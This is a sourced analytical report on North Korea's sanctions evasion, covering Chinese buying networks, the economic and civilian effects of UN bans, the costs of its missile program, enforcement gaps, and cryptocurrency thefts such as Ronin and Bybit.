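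China objected to any country enforcing "its domestic laws over China's enterprises and individuals" (VOA News, 2016, *Beijing Grumbles About US Sanctions on Chinese Firm*). But Chinese authorities were also investigating the company (Ching, 2016, *Chinese Company Charged with Facilitating North Korea Money Laundering*). A grand jury indicted the four in 2019. The charges remain allegations, and Wertz doubts that many of the foreigners charged in such cases will ever stand trial in the United States.

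The Treasury's 2009 listing of Kwangson made the trade harder. The company had run it openly before, but now needed about 20 shell and front companies at several banks. If the charges are true, the payments still continued for six years after the listing. The UN did not list Kwangson until March 2016, half a year after the alleged scheme had ended.

### Buying agents in China

*Stopping North Korea, Inc*, a Belfer Center study by John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines how North Korea's buyers saw the sanctions. It draws on three years of interviews with defectors who had worked for the country's state trading companies, which buy legal and illegal goods for the government. Park and Walsh treated these companies as a business and asked how they found partners, financed deals, arranged insurance and moved goods. They considered only whether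 sanctions denied North Korea weapons technology, not whether sanctions might force it to negotiate.

Park and Walsh's main finding was that North Korea's buyers had moved to China. Company managers used to make day trips across the border, and old North Korean or Russian freighters carried much of the cargo. After about 2009 the managers settled there with their families, often with diplomatic papers that let them stay for years. They learned the market and which firms could supply what. Park and Walsh described the results in Washington in November 2016, at an event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016).

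In a typical purchase, a private Chinese company acted as broker, buying the goods as if for itself and hiring other Chinese firms to transport them. The broker often covered the costs until the North Korean side paid on delivery, so no early payment drew attention. Such cargo was hard to pick out in Hong Kong's busy port. Part of the money was already in China. North Korean mines had come into production near the peak of coal prices, and Park argued that the government left much of the proceeds in China and used them for purchases, which kept those payments away from American banks.

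Each new round of sanctions made brokers' work riskier. The brokers stayed in the business but charged higher commissions, which attracted more capable firms. In Walsh's words, "the North Koreans monetized that risk". He and Park concluded that the sanctions had failed to deny North Korea weapons materials and had in some ways improved its ability to buy them.

The interviews support the first half of that claim better than the second. Jonathan Pollack, a Korea specialist at Brookings who commented on the paper, noted that the sample was small and that the interviews appeared to date from 2014. He also asked whether fees could rise beyond what North Korea could pay, and whether the trading companies formed one coordinated system or partly pursued their own interests.

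Even without sanctions, China's growth would have given North Korea better suppliers, and Park called it luck that the country bordered the largest growing economy. He also stressed the Chinese premier Wen Jiabao's visit to Pyongyang in October 2009. The agreements signed there showed Chinese businesses that trade with North Korea was legal, and cross-border trade rose sharply. Defectors can say that fees went up and brokers got better, but it is much harder for them to know how much of the improvement would have happened without sanctions.

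The effect of commissions on the total price supports Park and Walsh's argument, at least for small purchases. If a part costs 100,000 dollars and the broker's fee rises from 10 to 30 percent, the buyer pays 130,000 dollars instead of 110,000, an increase of 18 percent. A weapons program that needs a few such parts a year will pay the increase, but one that needs thousands and has no other source of foreign currency might not. Park and Walsh's interviews describe North Korea when it was still selling coal, before the Security Council moved to ban those sales.

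### Evidence that the bans hurt

Higher fees are themselves a cost. Daily NK's *Financial Sanctions Spurring NK Sophistication* reports Park's view that targeted sanctions achieve some of their aims against proliferation but also make trading companies more skilful. Wertz finds that the sanctions before 2016 impeded some of North Korea's arms sales and complicated its access to international finance. Neither can say how many months or years sanctions delayed a weapon, because nobody outside the country knows what its engineers had planned to finish by 2017.

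Supporters of sanctions argued that governments had not really tried to enforce them. One Free Korea (2014), an American blog that campaigned for tougher enforcement, agreed that North Korea had become better at evasion but noted that Iran, Al Qaeda and the Medellín drug cartel also had skilled money launderers, and that the Treasury had been effective against all three. On this view, sanctions enforcement against North Korea lacked investigators. Others pointed out that the broad sanctions began only in 2016, so they could hardly have cut off money to a program that tested an intercontinental missile the next year.

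The network was also vulnerable because few people ran it. *In China's Shadow* (2016), a six-month study by the Washington research group C4ADS and the Asan Institute in Seoul, used trade, shipping and company data to look for financial weak points. According to Park, the researchers found a small number of North Koreans abroad and could trace the Chinese firms one step away from them. If he is right, removing a few people could do a lot of damage. Replacements need time to learn the market, so Park and Walsh wanted governments to expel trade officials posing as diplomats and shorten the stay of the rest. They also suggested paying brokers to inform on one another.

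In 2013 several Chinese ministries issued a 236-page list of goods that Chinese firms could not sell to North Korea. Park called the effort a failure because North Korea tested more missiles afterwards, but that is weak evidence, since the missiles could have used parts bought earlier or made in North Korea. He was more hopeful about the arrest of Ma, which showed other Chinese traders that the government would now punish this business. Officials in Beijing had given him and Walsh the impression that China would not seal the border or end the trade, but might help to clean it up.

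### What North Korea learned to make

Brokers and their fees mattered only for goods North Korea had to buy abroad, and the list of those goods was getting shorter. By 2013, satellite images showed that the building housing the centrifuge hall Hecker had seen had doubled in size, which fitted Kemp and Pollack's view that the program was becoming less dependent on imports.

Much of this depended on machine tools. A computer-controlled machine tool cuts metal precisely to a programmed shape, so it can make centrifuge parts, rocket pumps and missile casings as well as tractor parts. State media began celebrating home-built models around 2009, even in a popular song. In January 2013 the Council froze the assets of a group of firms that included one maker, Ryonha Machinery. The freeze could hinder Ryonha's business abroad but had little effect on what its factories made for customers at home.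 Tools that North Korea had already imported or copied could also keep producing parts for years. The Council imposed a general ban on industrial machinery in December 2017, after the third intercontinental launch.

Experts and officials disagreed about where North Korea got the engine for its 2017 missiles. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, argued that August that it came from a Soviet family of engines and that smugglers had probably obtained it from Ukraine or Russia. The Ukrainian manufacturer denied any involvement. American intelligence officials told reporters that North Korea could probably build such engines itself. Both accounts suggest that import bans had limited effect. If Elleman was right, North Korea could still obtain closely guarded missile hardware after a decade of UN sanctions. If the officials were right,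 the ban on engines could do little because North Korea no longer needed to import them.

The evidence on fuel is less direct. The new missiles burned a toxic liquid called UDMH, which few countries make in quantity. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher in California, found North Korean technical papers on treating waste water from UDMH production and linked their lead author to a chemical complex at Hamhung, on the east coast. This evidence suggests that North Korea made the fuel itself, but does not establish how much. North Korea was also testing solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch faster because they do not need to fill the tanks first. In 2013, Resolution 2094 had added sodium perchlorate, a chemical used to make solid fuel, to the banned list.

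North Korea still used some foreign goods in its missile program. After the South Korean navy recovered debris from the rocket launched in December 2012, the UN Panel of Experts traced many of the electronic and other components to foreign makers. Several were ordinary commercial goods that no sanctions list covered. The trucks that carried North Korea's first intercontinental missiles in a 2012 parade were Chinese and had been sold as timber carriers. Park and Walsh expected some parts of the program to keep depending on foreign suppliers, so they still thought it was worth trying to block its purchases.

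Oil was the import North Korea could least replace, since it produces no significant amount itself. It bought 4.5 million barrels of refined products in 2016. The cap of December 2017 would have cut that by 89 percent, according to London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017), but governments never fully enforced it. The Council restricted crude much less. It set a limit of 4 million barrels a year, which analysts believe China was already sending through a pipeline, so even full compliance would not have reduced that supply. Because the government decides who gets fuel, it could also supply its missile units first, so a deeper cut would probably have affected farms and private lorries long before it affected the launchers.

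## 2018 to 2023: what sanctions cost North Korea and why weapons work continued

In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced that North Korea would stop testing nuclear devices and intercontinental missiles. He met President Trump in Singapore that June and again in Hanoi in February 2019. According to his foreign minister, Kim offered in Hanoi to dismantle the plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon if the Security Council lifted the parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that restricted the civilian economy. Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its warheads, missiles and any enrichment plants elsewhere.

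North Korea resumed short-range missile tests within three months and intercontinental ones in 2022. It carried out a record of around ninety missile tests that year while still blocking official imports to keep out COVID-19, according to Scott Snyder's *Missiles and macroeconomy mark North Korea's 2022 troubles*. The weapons work continued even though sanctions had hurt enough for Kim to make lifting them his main request.

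### The fall in trade

North Korea's exports fell 91 percent, from 2.9 billion dollars in 2016 to 260 million in 2019, according to the Cato Institute (2021). The Bank of Korea's count for 2019 is slightly higher. The table below combines the Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2022* (2023) with press reports of its other releases, Asia Business Daily's *Despite Sanctions, North Korea's Growth Rate Turns Positive After 3 Years* (2020) and The Korea Times' *N. Korea's economy expands 3.1% in 2023, snapping 3 year contraction* (2024). The trade figures for 2018 and 2020 are calculated from the bank's growth rates for 2019 and 2021.

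| Year | GDP growth | Exports (billion dollars) | Imports (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −4.1% | 0.24 | 2.60 |
| 2019 | +0.4% | 0.28 | 2.96 |
| 2020 | −4.5% | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 2021 | −0.1% | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 2022 | −0.2% | 0.16 | 1.43 |
| 2023 | +3.1% | 0.33 | 2.44 |

The UN bans cut North Korea's export earnings far more than its imports. In 2019 it imported almost $3 billion of goods, about $2.7 billion more than it exported. Nobody outside the country knows exactly how it paid the difference. Its reserves, Chinese tourists, workers abroad, smuggled coal and money stolen by its hackers probably all contributed.

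Imports collapsed only in 2020, after North Korea closed its border in January to keep out COVID-19. Jongkyu Lee, an economist at the Korea Development Institute in South Korea, separated the effects of sanctions from those of the border closure in *The Impacts of Economic Sanctions and COVID-19 on the North Korean Economy*. Lee estimated that sanctions reduced exports by 8.71 billion dollars and imports by 3.94 billion between 2017 and 2020. Each year, the country lost about 2.2 billion dollars of foreign currency and 1 billion dollars' worth of machinery and other capital goods. The border closure reduced imports by another 2 billion dollars in 2020 alone, mostly goods that the UN had never banned.

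Market prices in North Korea moved much less than trade did. Rice prices and the market exchange rate stayed fairly steady after the sanctions, as the Cato Institute noted, which led some observers to doubt that the bans affected the domestic economy. But the UN had not banned rice, and a steady exchange rate shows only that somebody was still supplying dollars. If the state was drawing down its savings to supply them, the damage would have shown up later.

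### Measuring the damage county by county

National figures cannot show how much of the decline sanctions caused, because harvests and government policy changed at the same time. *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares counties instead. If sanctions did the damage, counties that made banned goods should have lost more than other counties.

Kim and colleagues estimated how exposed each North Korean county was to UN export bans. They used a South Korean institute's record of all 2,960 companies mentioned in two North Korean state newspapers since 2000. The number of mentions up to 2015 served as a rough guide to each company's size, and so to which industries mattered in each county. They then calculated the share of each industry's exports that the UN later banned, which was almost 100 percent for textiles and zero for leather. A county's exposure is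 the average of these shares, weighted by each industry's size in the county. A county that made textiles and leather in equal measure would therefore have an exposure of about 50 percent. The average exposure was 55 percent.

The estimate uses night light as a measure of output. It compares satellite images of 174 counties from 2013 and 2019, taken at about 1:30 a.m., when most of the light probably comes from factories on night shift. Each extra 10 percentage points of exposure to the export bans was associated with a fall of about 2.9 percent in light. In Chinese counties of similar brightness and population density, a 1 percent change in light corresponds to a change of about 0.42 percent in GDP, so 10 points of exposure reduced a county's output by about 1.2 percent. Across the whole country, the estimated loss from the export bans alone was 6.9 percent of output.

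The evidence on banned imports is weaker. Counties that relied on these imports had been growing brighter before the sanctions, perhaps because the government was investing in heavy industry there, and the estimated effect depends on which year the comparison starts from. Prices provide better evidence. Kim and colleagues bought data on market prices for about 70 products in six cities and found that prices of goods under an import ban rose 38 percent. They found no such rise in Pyongyang, the capital. However, only eight of the products were under an import ban, and the difference between Pyongyang and the other cities is not statistically significant.

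Comparing counties misses losses that spread through the whole economy, for example when a county that loses its exports buys less from its neighbours. Kim and colleagues therefore built a model of trade among the counties and with the outside world. In the model, the export and import bans together cut manufacturing output by 12.9 percent and real income by 15.3 percent, and the export bans account for half of each loss. The Bank of Korea estimated that manufacturing fell 16.3 percent between 2017 and 2019, which would include the effects of other causes.

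The model is weakest at predicting losses in individual counties. Where it predicts that one county lost 10 percent more than another, the satellite data imply a difference of only about 1.8 percent. Kim and colleagues concede that the model may be wrong in some respects, though errors in the newspaper and light data would also weaken the match. The county comparison, the model and the Bank of Korea's figures all point to a substantial fall in manufacturing, so the direction and rough size of the loss are more reliable than the exact figure.

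### Night lights before and after the border closed

38 North's *A New Look at North Korea's Economic Redistribution During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) uses the same kind of satellite data to separate the sanctions years from the pandemic years. It reports that average light fell by 36.8 percent between January 2018 and January 2020, before the border closed. Light fell by 55.6 percent in agricultural districts and 23.5 percent in manufacturing districts, while central Pyongyang grew brighter.

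By Kim and colleagues' conversion, a fall in light of that size would mean a loss of about 17 percent of output, but the Bank of Korea's figures for 2018 and 2019 add up to a loss of less than 4 percent. Electricity may explain part of the gap, because North Korea depends heavily on hydropower and a dry year darkens towns and farms regardless of trade. The bank may also have missed losses that its production data did not cover. The study does not compare exposed and unexposed places, so it shows that the country was in trouble before the pandemic but not that sanctions were the cause.

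Between January 2020 and January 2022, light increased in most provinces, even though Chinese exports to North Korea fell by 81 percent in 2020. Light rose by 56.7 percent in Pyongyang and by more than 59 percent in agricultural districts. 38 North suggests that the country was recovering from a very low point and that the state moved resources into farming when food imports stopped. Power generation also rose by 7 percent between 2019 and 2021, so some of the extra light may reflect new dams more than higher economic output.

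### Harm to civilians

The Security Council exempted food and medicine from its bans, but aid still became slower and more expensive. Because of the 2017 ban on metal goods and machinery, charities had to apply for permission to send items such as water pumps, irrigation pipes and some medical equipment. Few banks would transfer money to North Korea, even for UN agencies. Korea Peace Now, a group that campaigns for a peace treaty, commissioned a 2019 report that attributed almost 4,000 deaths in 2018, mostly of young children, to delays and funding gaps caused by sanctions. The report estimated these deaths from the amount of missing aid, assuming that the aid would have saved lives at the usual rate.

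Sanctions also took work away from civilians. The bans on textiles and seafood hit factories and fishing ports that had little to do with missiles, and the price rises found by Kim and colleagues affected households outside the capital. In 2019, after the worst harvest in a decade, UN agencies estimated that about 10 million people, 40 percent of the population, did not have enough food. Drought, heat and poor farm policy contributed to the shortage. The UN Panel of Experts later concluded that sanctions had unintentionally worsened conditions, but that nobody could separate their effect from the other causes.

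North Korea's government chose to close the border, and the closure probably did more direct harm to food and medicine supplies in 2020 and 2021 than the UN bans did. It kept out fertilizer, drugs and aid workers as well as machinery. Rice prices stayed relatively stable, according to Jongkyu Lee, but the price of corn, which poorer households eat instead, rose sharply, as did the prices of other food and consumer goods.

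### What the weapons cost

Most public estimates of the program's cost come from the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a research body funded by the South Korean government. KIDA put the total cost of North Korea's nuclear weapons since the 1970s at $1.1 to $1.6 billion, according to The Citizen's *North Korea spends billions on developing nukes as people starve*. The reactors, fuel plants and reprocessing facilities cost $600 to $700 million of that, and the centrifuges and enrichment plant another $200 to $400 million. Each further nuclear test would cost $110 to $160 million.

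These figures are very rough. Six tests at that price would cost at least 660 million dollars. Adding the lowest estimate for the plants brings the total to nearly 1.5 billion, well above KIDA's lower total, so either the earlier tests were cheaper or the categories overlap. Even KIDA's upper total is only about 6 percent of North Korea's national income in 2022, and less than the 2.2 billion dollars of foreign currency that Jongkyu Lee estimates sanctions cost the country every year.

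North Korea spends more on missiles than on warheads because it fires so many. KIDA estimated that the 33 missiles it launched in the first months of 2022 cost 400 to 650 million dollars, according to The Independent's *North Korea likely spent $650m on flurry of missile launches this year* (2022). KIDA put the cost of an intercontinental missile at 20 to 30 million dollars. *North Korea spends money it needs for food on missiles* (December 2022) applied KIDA's upper prices to the launches so far that year and got 240 million dollars for eight intercontinental missiles, about 250 million for 50 short-range missiles and 75 million for five intermediate-range missiles.

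The total of 565 million dollars is about three and a half times North Korea's recorded exports for 2022 and about 2 percent of its national income, which the Bank of Korea put at 36.7 trillion South Korean won, or about 28 billion dollars. North Korea publishes its state budget mostly as percentages, so the total can't be compared directly with government revenue. The total could be far too high. The American research organisation RAND estimated that a short-range missile costs only 2 to 3 million dollars, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Should Cover Food Shortages with Money for Missiles*. At RAND's lower price for short-range missiles and KIDA's lower price for intercontinental missiles, the two groups would have cost 260 million dollars instead of 490 million.

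South Korean officials often converted these sums into food. At early 2023 prices, the money for eight intercontinental missiles would have bought about 900,000 tonnes of corn, slightly more than the 860,000 tonnes the CIA thought North Korea was short of in 2022. But the comparison assumes the state could have spent the same money abroad. Much of a missile's cost is domestic labour, steel and electricity, and the money spent on these could not have bought foreign grain. Only the imported electronics, special materials and machine tools require foreign currency, and they may be a small part of the total. A loss of export income therefore puts less pressure on the program than the dollar totals suggest.

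### Why the military came first

North Korea has run its arms industry as a separate economy since the 1970s, with its own factories, mines and trading companies. Planners assign it steel, electricity and fuel before civilian industry gets any. Kim Jong Il called his policy "military first", and the arms industry kept its priority under his son's policy of developing the economy and nuclear weapons in parallel.

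A common explanation of this priority is that a dictator needs the loyalty of only a small number of people. *Efficacy of Economic Sanctions against North Korea* applies this idea to a supreme leader who controls all the country's resources and shares enough of them with a small group of supporters to stay in power. In this model, if sanctions shrink the total, he gives that group a larger fraction and everyone else absorbs the loss. The paper tests the prediction with night lights and finds that each additional sanction widened the gap between Pyongyang and the rest of the country by about 0.4 percent.

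Yong Suk Lee's *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* (2016) found a similar pattern under earlier sanctions, when China was not taking part. Pyongyang, the trading towns near China and the manufacturing cities grew brighter at night relative to other places. This protection seems to have had limits once China joined the sanctions. *Are economic sanctions against north korea effective?*, a study of 25 cities, found that growth in light slowed from 2016, including in Pyongyang.

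The 38 North data suggest that the state also protected the weapons program. Before the pandemic, light in districts with nuclear facilities fell by 18.7 percent, about half the average national decline. In the next two years, districts with nuclear, missile or chemical sites grew between 34 and 43 percent brighter. Over both periods combined, nuclear districts became roughly 9 to 16 percent brighter than in January 2018, while agricultural districts were still about 30 percent dimmer. Few districts have weapons-related sites, and 38 North warns that it cannot establish statistical significance for them. A district's lights also come from houses and ordinary factories, so the increase need not mean more weapons work.

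At a party congress in January 2021, Kim Jong Un admitted that the national economic plan had failed and set out a list of new weapons to develop, including smaller nuclear warheads and solid-fuel intercontinental missiles. Jerome Sauvage, who led the UN's work in North Korea from 2009 to 2013, told VOA that the government cared about its people's health and nutrition but put security above everything else.

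The civilian and military economies were never completely separate. Army trading companies ran many of the coal mines and fishing boats, so the 2017 bans also took income from the military. Kim could make up for that by moving money from civilian budgets, so sanctions could reduce the army's funds without reducing what the missile engineers received.

### Weapons as a condition of survival

Many scholars think that no sanction could have persuaded Kim to disarm, because he believes he would lose power without the bomb. They usually cite Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the disarmament deal had been a way to make Libya easier to attack. If Kim thinks disarming could get him killed, he has good reason to accept a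 13 percent fall in manufacturing instead. In September 2022 he had a law passed on the use of nuclear weapons and called the country's nuclear status "irreversible".

In *Hard Target* (2017), the political scientist Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland make a broader version of this case, covering both sanctions and inducements such as aid and trade. Sanctions worked badly because a repressive government could push the costs onto its population, and because China's trade with North Korea grew as other countries withdrew. Inducements also had little effect. The leadership wanted foreign money but was reluctant to give up some control of foreign trade, so it turned down or distorted openings that might have created independent businesses. Haggard and Noland conclude that governments should expect gradual results at best.

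The talks in Hanoi are the main evidence against the strongest form of this view. Kim was willing to give up part of the nuclear program in exchange for an end to the recent trade sanctions. The eight-year freeze at Yongbyon that began in 1994 is also evidence against it. Sceptics reply that he was offering little if North Korea could enrich uranium elsewhere, as American intelligence believed, and that he had stopped testing in 2018 only after declaring his nuclear force complete. On either reading, sanctions led to a negotiation over part of the program. It is impossible to know whether a deal on Yongbyon would have led to more, since none was made in Hanoi.

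Haggard and Noland finished *Hard Target* before the harshest sanctions took effect, so one could argue that North Korea had never faced sanctions severe enough to test how well it could resist them.

### Uneven enforcement

Supporters of tougher sanctions argue that the Security Council's bans looked nearly total but left large gaps at sea. In a typical transfer, a North Korean ship switches off the transponder that broadcasts its position and moves its cargo to another vessel outside port, where customs officers cannot inspect it. The other vessel then enters port as if it had come from somewhere else.

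In March 2020 the UN Panel of Experts reported an estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal between January and August 2019, worth about 370 million dollars. Most of it was transferred from ship to ship onto Chinese barges. China's customs recorded none of it, so by that estimate North Korea's total exports for the year were more than twice the official figure. The United States and other governments also estimated that tankers delivered between 1.4 and 3.9 million barrels of refined oil to North Korea in the first ten months of 2019, depending on how full they were. The yearly limit was 500,000 barrels. China and Russia disputed such estimates and blocked American attempts to have the UN committee declare the limit reached.

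China did not want North Korea to have nuclear weapons, but it did not want the country to collapse either. A collapse would send refugees into China and might put a unified, American-allied Korea on its border. In December 2019 China and Russia proposed that the UN Security Council lift its bans on seafood, textiles and statues and let North Korean workers stay abroad.

Kim and colleagues' model gives some support to the claim that stricter enforcement would have hurt far more. In the model, much of the country's resilience comes from its trade deficit, which more than tripled after the sanctions. If North Korea had been unable to import more than it earned, the existing bans would have cut manufacturing output by 22 percent instead of 12.9 percent. If all trade had stopped, output would have fallen by 43.7 percent and real income by 55.9 percent. The last tenth of pre-sanction trade accounts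 for about half the loss, because an economy with almost no imports cannot easily replace the few essential goods it still buys.

Smuggling still made up for only part of the loss. Even if coal smuggling had continued at the same rate until December 2019, smuggled coal and recorded exports would have totaled little more than 800 million dollars, less than a third of exports in 2016.

The border closure provides a rough test of what near-total isolation would do. It restricted trade more than Security Council sanctions had, and it lasted more than two years. Recorded trade in 2021 was 710 million dollars, about a fifth of the 2019 level. Yet North Korea restarted its plutonium reactor that year, after a pause of more than two years, and fired a record number of missiles in 2022. This suggests that a lack of imports could not quickly halt the program.

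Advocates of stricter sanctions can answer that the test was incomplete. North Korea had foreign parts in stock, its crude oil supply probably continued, and its hackers kept earning money abroad. Two or three years may also be too short for machines to wear out. These objections are fair, and they leave open the possibility that ten years of complete enforcement would have crippled the program. But the state would have decided who bore the shortages, and farmers would probably have been hit first, as with the oil cap, so a sanctions policy strict enough to work would probably have caused a famine before it stopped the weapons program.

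### The states that never tried

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that North Korea is a misleading case for judging sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he claims that sanctions rarely halt a nuclear program already under way but have often deterred states from starting one. In the late 1970s the US Congress made the threat credible by passing laws that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without safeguards. Governments that depended on American trade, aid or protection could see in advance what they would lose by building a bomb. The governments that went ahead mostly had little to lose or did not expect the US to carry out the threat.

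Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons, and the threat of sanctions deters the seven with the most to lose. The other three go ahead, and US sanctions fail to stop them. Anyone who studies only imposed sanctions will count three failures in three cases and miss the seven governments that the threat deterred.

In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) found statistical evidence that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the policy began, and that this accounts for much of the worldwide decline in new programs. He also compared Taiwan with Pakistan. Taiwan relied on American arms and gave up its nuclear work under pressure. Pakistan faced similar laws, but Washington waived them in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build the bomb.

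North Korea fits the argument as a state that threats could not deter. When it began its program, it had almost no trade with the United States and received no American aid, and its main partners were the Soviet Union and China. In an H-Diplo/ISSF scholarly review discussion of Miller's later book, one contributor noted that Miller had also written, with Vipin Narang, about why most theories of international relations failed to explain North Korea's success.

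Causes other than the threat of sanctions could also have kept states from seeking nuclear weapons. States that depend on the United States are often its allies, and an ally under American military protection has less need for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the end of the Cold War also reduced demand. Miller's comparison over time helps, since many of those alliances existed before the sanctions laws, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the threat from the effect of protection. The argument also offers little guidance on what to do about a state that already has nuclear weapons.

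If the threat of sanctions works mainly on other governments, imposing them on North Korea can be worthwhile even if it will never yield, because threats soon stop deterring if nobody carries them out. North Korean civilians then suffer for a policy that benefits people elsewhere, which is harder to defend than a policy meant to change their own government's behaviour.

Deterrence also depends on the threat ending when a state complies. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Miller (2019), in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, warned that such sanctions were losing their value. He wanted governments to provide prompt and meaningful relief after a deal, if necessary with export credits for companies that were afraid to return.

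## 2015 to 2025: theft from banks and cryptocurrency firms

Stolen money probably helped North Korea keep importing after the UN bans cut its exports. Its hackers began with banks and moved on to cryptocurrency firms, from which they had stolen about 6.75 billion dollars by the end of 2025. That total comes from Chainalysis, an American company that traces blockchain payments, as reported in Help Net Security's *Crypto theft in 2025* (2025).

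### From banks to cryptocurrency

In February 2016 hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent false payment orders for about 951 million dollars to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept dollar reserves. The New York Fed blocked most of them, reportedly after the word "Jupiter" in the address of a Manila bank branch matched the name of a ship on the Iran sanctions list. About 81 million dollars reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared into casinos. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) attributes the theft to a unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency.

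The hackers got away with less than a tenth of what they tried to steal. They tried other banks too. An American indictment unsealed in 2021 accused three North Koreans of trying to steal more than 1.2 billion dollars from banks in several countries between 2015 and 2019. Bank theft is vulnerable to the same controls that make financial sanctions possible, because the money has to pass through institutions that check names and can hold a payment. Cryptocurrency can move from one wallet to another without passing through such an institution.

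According to the MSMT, the bureau formed a specialised team in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, which later split into TraderTraitor and CryptoCore. The MSMT attributes the move into cryptocurrency to tightening sanctions, a worsening economy at home and the young industry's weak security. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S. to Crack Down on North Korea’s Escalating Cybertheft* notes that North Korean cyberattacks seem to have increased markedly around September 2017, when the Security Council banned the country's textile exports. But the price of bitcoin rose more than tenfold that year, so exchanges would have become tempting targets even without new sanctions.

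### Ronin, DMM Bitcoin and Bybit

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022 hackers emptied its bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains and holds the deposits in the meantime. Withdrawals needed approval from five of nine keys, and the hackers had obtained five. They took more than 600 million dollars, and the company behind Ronin didn't notice for six days.

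In May 2024, TraderTraitor hackers stole $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. One of them had posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and sent a fake pre-interview test to an employee of Ginco, the company that supplied the exchange's wallet software. The test gave the hackers access to the employee's computer and, through it, to Ginco's network. Some months later they used that access to alter a transfer request from DMM Bitcoin so that the money went to their own wallets.

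In February 2025 TraderTraitor stole about 1.46 billion dollars from the Dubai exchange Bybit, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The group again got in through a supplier, this time the company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers from its reserves. An exchange can lose its customers' money this way even if its own computers are well guarded. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within days. The MSMT counts at least 2 billion dollars stolen through suppliers from Bybit, DMM Bitcoin and the Indian exchange WazirX.

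The hackers carried out these thefts by deceiving people, and none required breaking the cryptography that protects a wallet. They usually posed as investors, executives or recruiters and built trust before sending a harmful file or link. They have used AI chatbots to write more convincing messages. The hackers had mostly targeted programmers at cryptocurrency companies, but in early 2025 some also began to target business managers.

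DMM Bitcoin closed after it was robbed. WazirX lost 45 percent of its users' assets and had not resumed normal business by October 2025. Bybit covered its loss, though its customers rushed to withdraw their money. The MSMT puts those withdrawals at 4 million dollars, but it cites a news report whose headline gives 4 billion, which is far more plausible for an exchange of Bybit's size.

A few large thefts make up most of the total. The MSMT lists 31 thefts for 2024, and the three largest account for 70 percent of the money stolen. In the first nine months of 2025, the Bybit theft alone accounts for 89 percent. CryptoPotato's *North Korea Stole Over $2B in Crypto in 2025* reports that the year's largest theft by any hacker was more than 1,000 times the size of the typical one, a ratio Chainalysis had never seen. Theft is therefore a much less regular source of income than coal was, because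 one success or failure can change the year's total by a billion dollars.

### Yearly totals

No public body keeps a single agreed count. The table sets Chainalysis's figures, in billions of dollars, beside those of governments and the UN.

| Year | Chainalysis | Governments and the UN |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 0.3 | – |
| Highest year before 2022 | 0.52 | – |
| 2022 | almost 1.7 | about 1 (UN) |
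| 2023 | – | about 0.8 (MSMT) |
| 2024 | 1.34 | 1.19 (MSMT) |
| 2025 | 2.02 (to early December) | 1.65 (MSMT, January to September); more than 2 (US State Department, whole year) |

Three of these figures are calculated from reported increases. BeInCrypto reports that the 2025 total was about 570 percent higher than the 2020 total, and CryptoPotato reports that it was $681 million higher than the 2024 total. The MSMT reports that its 2024 total was about 50 percent higher than the 2023 total. OCCRP's *U.S. and South Korea Sanction North Korean Cybercrime Bureaus* (2023) gives the figures for 2022 and for the earlier record, and 247patrick's *Up to 50% of North Korean Missiles Funded With Stolen Crypto* (2023) gives the UN's lower estimate for 2022.

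The counts differ partly because they rest on different standards of proof. The MSMT includes only thefts that its member governments could attribute to North Korea with high certainty, and it warns that the true total may be higher. Attribution can be uncertain even within one report. The MSMT's table lists TraderTraitor as responsible for a $55 million theft from the Turkish exchange BTCTurk, while one of the MSMT's private partners blamed North Korean IT workers.

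The periods also differ. The MSMT's 2025 figure of 1.65 billion dollars stops in September, whereas Chainalysis's count runs to early December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*. In January 2026 the US State Department said that North Korea had stolen another 400 million dollars in the three months after the MSMT report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Adding that to the MSMT's figure gives 2.05 billion, almost the same as Chainalysis's figure. Chainalysis helped the MSMT compile its count, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent counts would be.

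Totals also vary with coin prices. Most counts value coins at the moment of the theft, so a coin stolen at a price peak may add more to the total than the thieves ever receive for it. Press and government accounts put the Bybit theft at 1.4 to 1.5 billion dollars. Simple errors also circulate. In a speech at the UN, Australia's ambassador gave the 2024 total as 1.9 billion dollars, apparently a slip for 1.19 billion (Larsen 2026, *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) Second Report Launch Event*).

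The long-run total is better supported than the yearly totals. Chainalysis's total of $6.75 billion includes about $3.4 billion stolen before 2024. Similarly, the UN Panel of Experts said in its final report, in March 2024, that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency firms between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion.

### Turning stolen coins into cash

Blockchains are public, so exchanges and investigators can follow stolen coins from wallet to wallet. A thief has to break that trail and then find a buyer who will pay ordinary money.

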